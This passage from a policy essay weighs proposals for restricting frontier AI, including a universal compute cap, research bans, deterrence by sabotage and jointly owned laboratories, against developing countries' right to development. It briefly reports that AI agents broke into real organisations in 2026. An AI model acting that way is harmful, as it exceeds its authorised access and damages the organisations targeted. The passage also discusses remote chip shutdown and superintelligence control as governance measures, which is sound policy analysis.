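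Even in the United States, which leads in AI, much of the public doesn't share the experts' view of it. Infobae cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 56 per cent of experts, but only 17 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The minister could reasonably ask why either group should decide how much risk Ugandans may take for the sake of better hospitals.

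Her argument is powerful, but the loss isn't as certain as she assumes. The IMF's forecast depends heavily on electricity and skills, and the gain from building AI is even harder to predict than the gain from using it. She has a very strong case against a restriction that takes a working diagnostic tool out of her clinics. If the restriction only stops Uganda from training a frontier model it couldn't afford anyway, she would struggle to name a patient who dies because of it. She might still object for the sake of later generations, for whom the option to train one could be worth much more.

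Disagreement among experts over whether the danger is 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is no reason to act as if it were zero. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel both warn that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to be of use. But the *International AI Safety Report* also warns that governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work. If that happened with a ban on building AI, Ugandans would bear the consequences of a mistake made by officials in Washington.

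The hardest complaint to answer is that others have made the decision. People outside rich countries also worry about catastrophe. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* was written by scientists from all five UN regions, including a Ugandan, an Ethiopian and a Burkinabe. Its central warning is that safeguards aren't keeping up with what AI can do. But this warning is about AI in general rather than AI in poor countries. The panel also has no mandate to recommend policy, and the governments that control the chips still decide who may buy them.

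The leading governments' own conduct is a fair test of their reasons. A government that believes frontier AI is too dangerous for Uganda has a much stronger reason to stop its own developers, who are far more likely to build something dangerous. If it lets them continue, it is in much the same position as the driver in Shue's climate example. It may reply that its laboratories are safer, or that a hostile rival would overtake it if it stopped. Both replies could be true. But outsiders would need to be able to check the first, and the second is no reason to restrict Uganda, which isn't a rival. If the leading governments accepted the same limit, the minister could still complain that nobody had consulted her, but she could no longer say that they were asking Ugandans to make a sacrifice they refused to make themselves.

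## Which forms of restriction could respect the right?

A Ugandan minister who agreed that some AI is too dangerous to build could still object to a rule that others wrote for her country. The Declaration on the Right to Development doesn't mention technology treaties, but its clauses suggest four questions to ask about one:

- Do the countries that the rule restricts help to make it? Article 2(3) requires "active, free and meaningful participation". It concerns a government and its own people, so applying it between states is an extension, but the duty to cooperate in article 3(3) supports it.
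- Does the rule apply equally? The preamble grants nations equality of opportunity for development.
- Does it leave people free to build AI below the danger level? This follows from the words "contribute to" in article 1(1) and from a government's right to make its own development policy.
- Does it replace what people lose, including the chance to learn by building? Article 4(2) calls for means and facilities, and article 7 would have states spend the savings from disarmament on development.

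### A cap on everyone

The most detailed proposal is the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would put the same ceiling on training in every member state. None of its fifteen articles is about developing countries. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already drafted a treaty with the same main provision, as well as provisions for emergency plans, an enforcement agency and whistleblower protection.

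The same ceiling would apply to OpenAI and a university in Accra, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. Power over the rule would be much less equal. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and either country could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. The Council could also amend the agreement without the other members' consent. Those members could suggest amendments, but the Council is "not obligated to adopt them".

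Suppose Kenya joined and wanted to train a national model the size of the small Apertus model. It would have to show the technical body all its code and training data and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would visit the data centre, and training couldn't begin until both had approved it in writing. An American laboratory would also need American and Chinese approval, but not Kenya's. If Kenya suspected a secret American project, it could request a short-notice inspection, but the Council would have to agree by consensus, so the United States could block it.

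Scher and colleagues defend this structure as reflecting "the underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement would work without the two leading powers, and a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. The Council may add members, and every party may attend a review conference every three years. Kenya would not have to contribute to the regular budget, which Council members would pay.

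These are good reasons to give the United States and China a veto over raising the cap, but not over approving a Swahili translation model well below it. Regional representatives could vote on such approvals while American and Chinese inspectors still saw everything.

The main advantage of a treaty over an export control is that the countries it restricts have consented, but the MIRI draft has only part of this advantage. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to a country that stayed out. If they had credible evidence that the country was trying to build superintelligence, they could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its larger groups of chips.

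Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. Their agreement would also forbid members to use such attacks as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or extracting resources. If they are right about the danger, this is a strong reply. But a country that can't keep its computers outside the agreement isn't joining it very freely.

Critics can also object that a universal cap freezes existing advantages. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed cap by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. If nobody may train a better model, the leading one remains the best available throughout the halt, which could last decades, and its owner can keep charging foreign clinics and ministries for it. Many of these models are open, but most of the strongest are not. The leaders could answer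 the objection by offering access to those models at cost while the cap lasted.

### Limits on research

The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the cap ineffective. Members may not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. The restricted subjects include more efficient AI chips and ways to train general-purpose models with far less computing, the discovery a country with few chips would most want to make.

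Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check that people obey limits on frontier AI research. Laboratories that do high-risk work might have to submit their results for review before publication, and people who broke the rules could go to prison. He cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. A university in Accra that never came near a cap on computing power could therefore still break the research rules.

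Scher mentions a rule that would limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data, to keep the model from doing AI research. A Ghanaian model trained that way would probably also be less useful to Ghanaian programmers.

Scher and colleagues write that they aren't excited about restricting research, but they argue that without such limits, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be worse. They want a narrow ban, and their draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate models. The technical body could permit a medical model above the cap. But Scher admits that governments could misuse some of the enforcement tools to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research.

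If the danger is as great as claimed, it justifies some limit on research, but the limit would still be unfair because companies would keep their knowledge of secret training methods while outsiders might not be allowed to rediscover or publish them. The rule would be fairer if scientists from countries behind the frontier sat on the reviewing body and each ban lapsed unless the reviewers renewed it.

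### A freeze on newcomers

A freeze would let existing frontier developers continue but bar anyone else from starting. Inspectors would have fewer sites to watch, and the existing developers have the most experience with dangerous models. But the AI agents that broke into real organisations in 2026 came from those developers. A freeze would also divide countries into two classes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but without the treaty's promise of disarmament. Perhaps for that reason, few people openly propose a freeze.

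In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restriction that comes fairly close to respecting the right. They expect the superpowers to restrain one another through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, or risked losing control of it, could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Otherwise the superpowers would go on developing AI.

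They also want to keep AI chips from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the recipient, and a chip could disable itself if someone took it to the wrong country.

This strategy doesn't target ordinary developing countries, and in one respect it would leave them freer than the MIRI draft would. Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose a cap on training, so Kenya could train a national model without American and Chinese signatures if an exporter could sell it the chips. But they do suggest an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist, and they note that some leading models already beat experts on many virology tests. In time, the ban could cover every strong open model unless developers learn to remove that knowledge reliably.

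The strategy does much worse on participation and equality. Governments strong enough to attack a data centre would decide which projects were too dangerous, and Kenya would have no say. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to ensure that "the broader Western world remains at the forefront", which comes close to the ranking of countries that supporters of the right object to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if data centres became very hard to sabotage, this kind of deterrence would depend on missiles and could lead to nuclear escalation, which would also harm countries with no part in the standoff.

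Hendrycks and colleagues don't mean the standoff to last for decades, and they doubt that the fairer alternative would work. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that a treaty without verification would be unenforceable. This is a good objection to a voluntary pause but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, which consists largely of ways to verify compliance.

### A jointly owned laboratory

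Governments once discussed joint ownership of nuclear technology. In 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, proposed to the UN that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first, and the plan failed. A joint AI laboratory would raise the same question of what those in the lead give up and when.

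The strictest proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described in 2023. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most mental work.) The consortium would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits. Anyone could still build models for narrow tasks. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose, so a universal cap could eventually lead to a joint laboratory.

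*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a smaller club, in which the United States and its allies would buy computers together and train a frontier model on them. People in member countries could use the model over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each country could receive a copy, adapt it and offer it to local users. Receiving a copy would serve the right to development much better, because local engineers would learn from adapting it. But a club of American allies would probably exclude most developing countries.

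Even countries that join a shared AI project could have little part in its decisions or its work. At CERN, each full member has one vote and pays according to its national income. India and Pakistan are associate members, so they pay less but can't vote. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, does more to spread skills. Its seven members mostly contribute parts instead of money, and they share the knowledge the project produces. India made the huge steel vessel that surrounds the reactor. But the project is many years late, partly because it is hard to coordinate parts from so many countries.

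AI training is harder to divide. One team has to run the main computation, and a laboratory that guards a dangerous model can't give every member a copy. But members could collect data in their own languages, test the model and send engineers to the central team for a few years. A Kenyan engineer who joined that team would probably learn more than she could from using a finished service. The laboratory would have to reserve places for people like her, because otherwise it would mostly hire from countries that already have many specialists.

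### Restraint in exchange for access

A country that doesn't expect to build frontier AI might gladly promise not to if it received something it needed more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* treats shared benefits as an incentive to sign. In a 2025 paper, Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues distinguished between sharing resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and the money made from AI. Sharing resources does the most to make up for the lost chance to learn by building AI.

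The MIRI draft doesn't offer much. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another without national quotas, so Kenya would be better off than under the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Council could limit global chip production. In a hypothetical series of steps towards the agreement, Scher and colleagues mention pooling resources to spare countries the cost of fully independent programmes, but they don't propose a fund or an amount. They also suggest encouraging countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and using economic sanctions if that isn't enough.

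*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres that explicitly serve developing countries and let them train and adapt models as well as run them. Development banks would help fund the centres, and independent reviewers would oversee who gets access. The paper presents this as a way to reduce dependence on large technology companies rather than as a reward for accepting restrictions, but a treaty could use the same plan.

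Such a centre needn't be very expensive. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 10,000 H100 chips would cost about $310 million. Running at 30 per cent of peak speed for a year, they could do:

10,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is enough to train about 14 models like the larger Apertus or 130 like the smaller one, though only the smaller ones would be legal under the MIRI cap. Buildings, electricity and staff would add a good deal to the cost, and the chips would need replacing after a few years. But the chips would cost only about twice the first three-year budget of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund, before adjusting for inflation. Engineers from dozens of countries could learn by using them.

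In a footnote, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes a practical argument for sharing benefits with the Global South. It compares this to the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that provide genetic resources, such as plants, receive a share of the benefits. Biosafety failures in poor countries can endanger rich ones, and misuse of AI there might too, so rich countries have a selfish reason to offer a deal.

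A deal that pays countries for restraint favours those that might otherwise build a dangerous model. India might one day build one, so it could ask a high price, while Chad couldn't, so its promise is worth almost nothing. But Chadians have the same right to development as Indians, and a fund that respected the right would give out money according to need.

Suppliers can also break their promises. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, points out that countries without advanced chips have to rent them from countries that have legal authority over the chips. It proposes a tax on use that would benefit both groups. The tax would give poorer countries some income, but it wouldn't protect their access. In June 2026, foreign customers lost access to two American models without warning.

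A country might lose the use of chips even on its own soil. The MIRI draft allows for devices that would let the Council disable chips remotely, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest chips that stop working unless the supplier keeps renewing their authorisation. There is a good reason for such controls, since a country could otherwise take the chips and then ignore the rules. But a treaty could also protect the recipient by requiring several parties, including one the recipient had chosen, to agree before anyone switched off a chip. It could also let the recipient suspend its own promise if a supplier cut off access without proving a breach.

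### The four designs compared

The table applies the four questions to each design. For the universal cap, it follows the terms of the MIRI draft.

| Design | Do restricted countries help make the rule? | Does it apply equally? | Is building below the danger level free? | Does it replace what is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal cap | Barely, because the United States and China decide | The cap does, but the votes don't | Small models are free, larger ones need approval, and research is limited | Partly, through easier access to chips |
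| Freeze on newcomers | No | No | Only up to a level the leaders choose | Not unless the leaders add something |
| Joint laboratory | Yes, if they are full members | Among members, at best | Yes, for narrow models | Partly, and more if their engineers work there |
| Restraint for access | Yes, but poor countries bargain from weakness | No | It depends on the deal | Yes, if the deal includes computers for training |

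A freeze does worst because its main fault is the inequality itself, which money can't remove. A country might accept a freeze in return for enough help, but it would be giving up its equal standing. A joint laboratory could be fair to its members, but it would also need a cap to stop everyone else from training frontier models. The fairness of that cap matters most to countries that can't join.

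The universal cap is the easiest to improve. Its training limit is already the same for everyone, and its designers could add a computing centre, wider voting rights and an expiry date for research bans without raising that limit. Persuading the United States and China to share their votes would be harder, especially with countries that pay nothing towards the budget. Giving seats to regions rather than to every country might be a realistic compromise.

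The order of the steps also matters, because poorer countries that accept inspections before the computing centre opens will have little leverage when the money arrives late, as climate finance did. Few of these countries are near the danger level, so the leading countries could accept the cap and open the centre before inspectors begin approving national models in Nairobi or Accra. Chip tracking would still have to cover every country from the start, because companies could otherwise escape the cap by moving their chips abroad.
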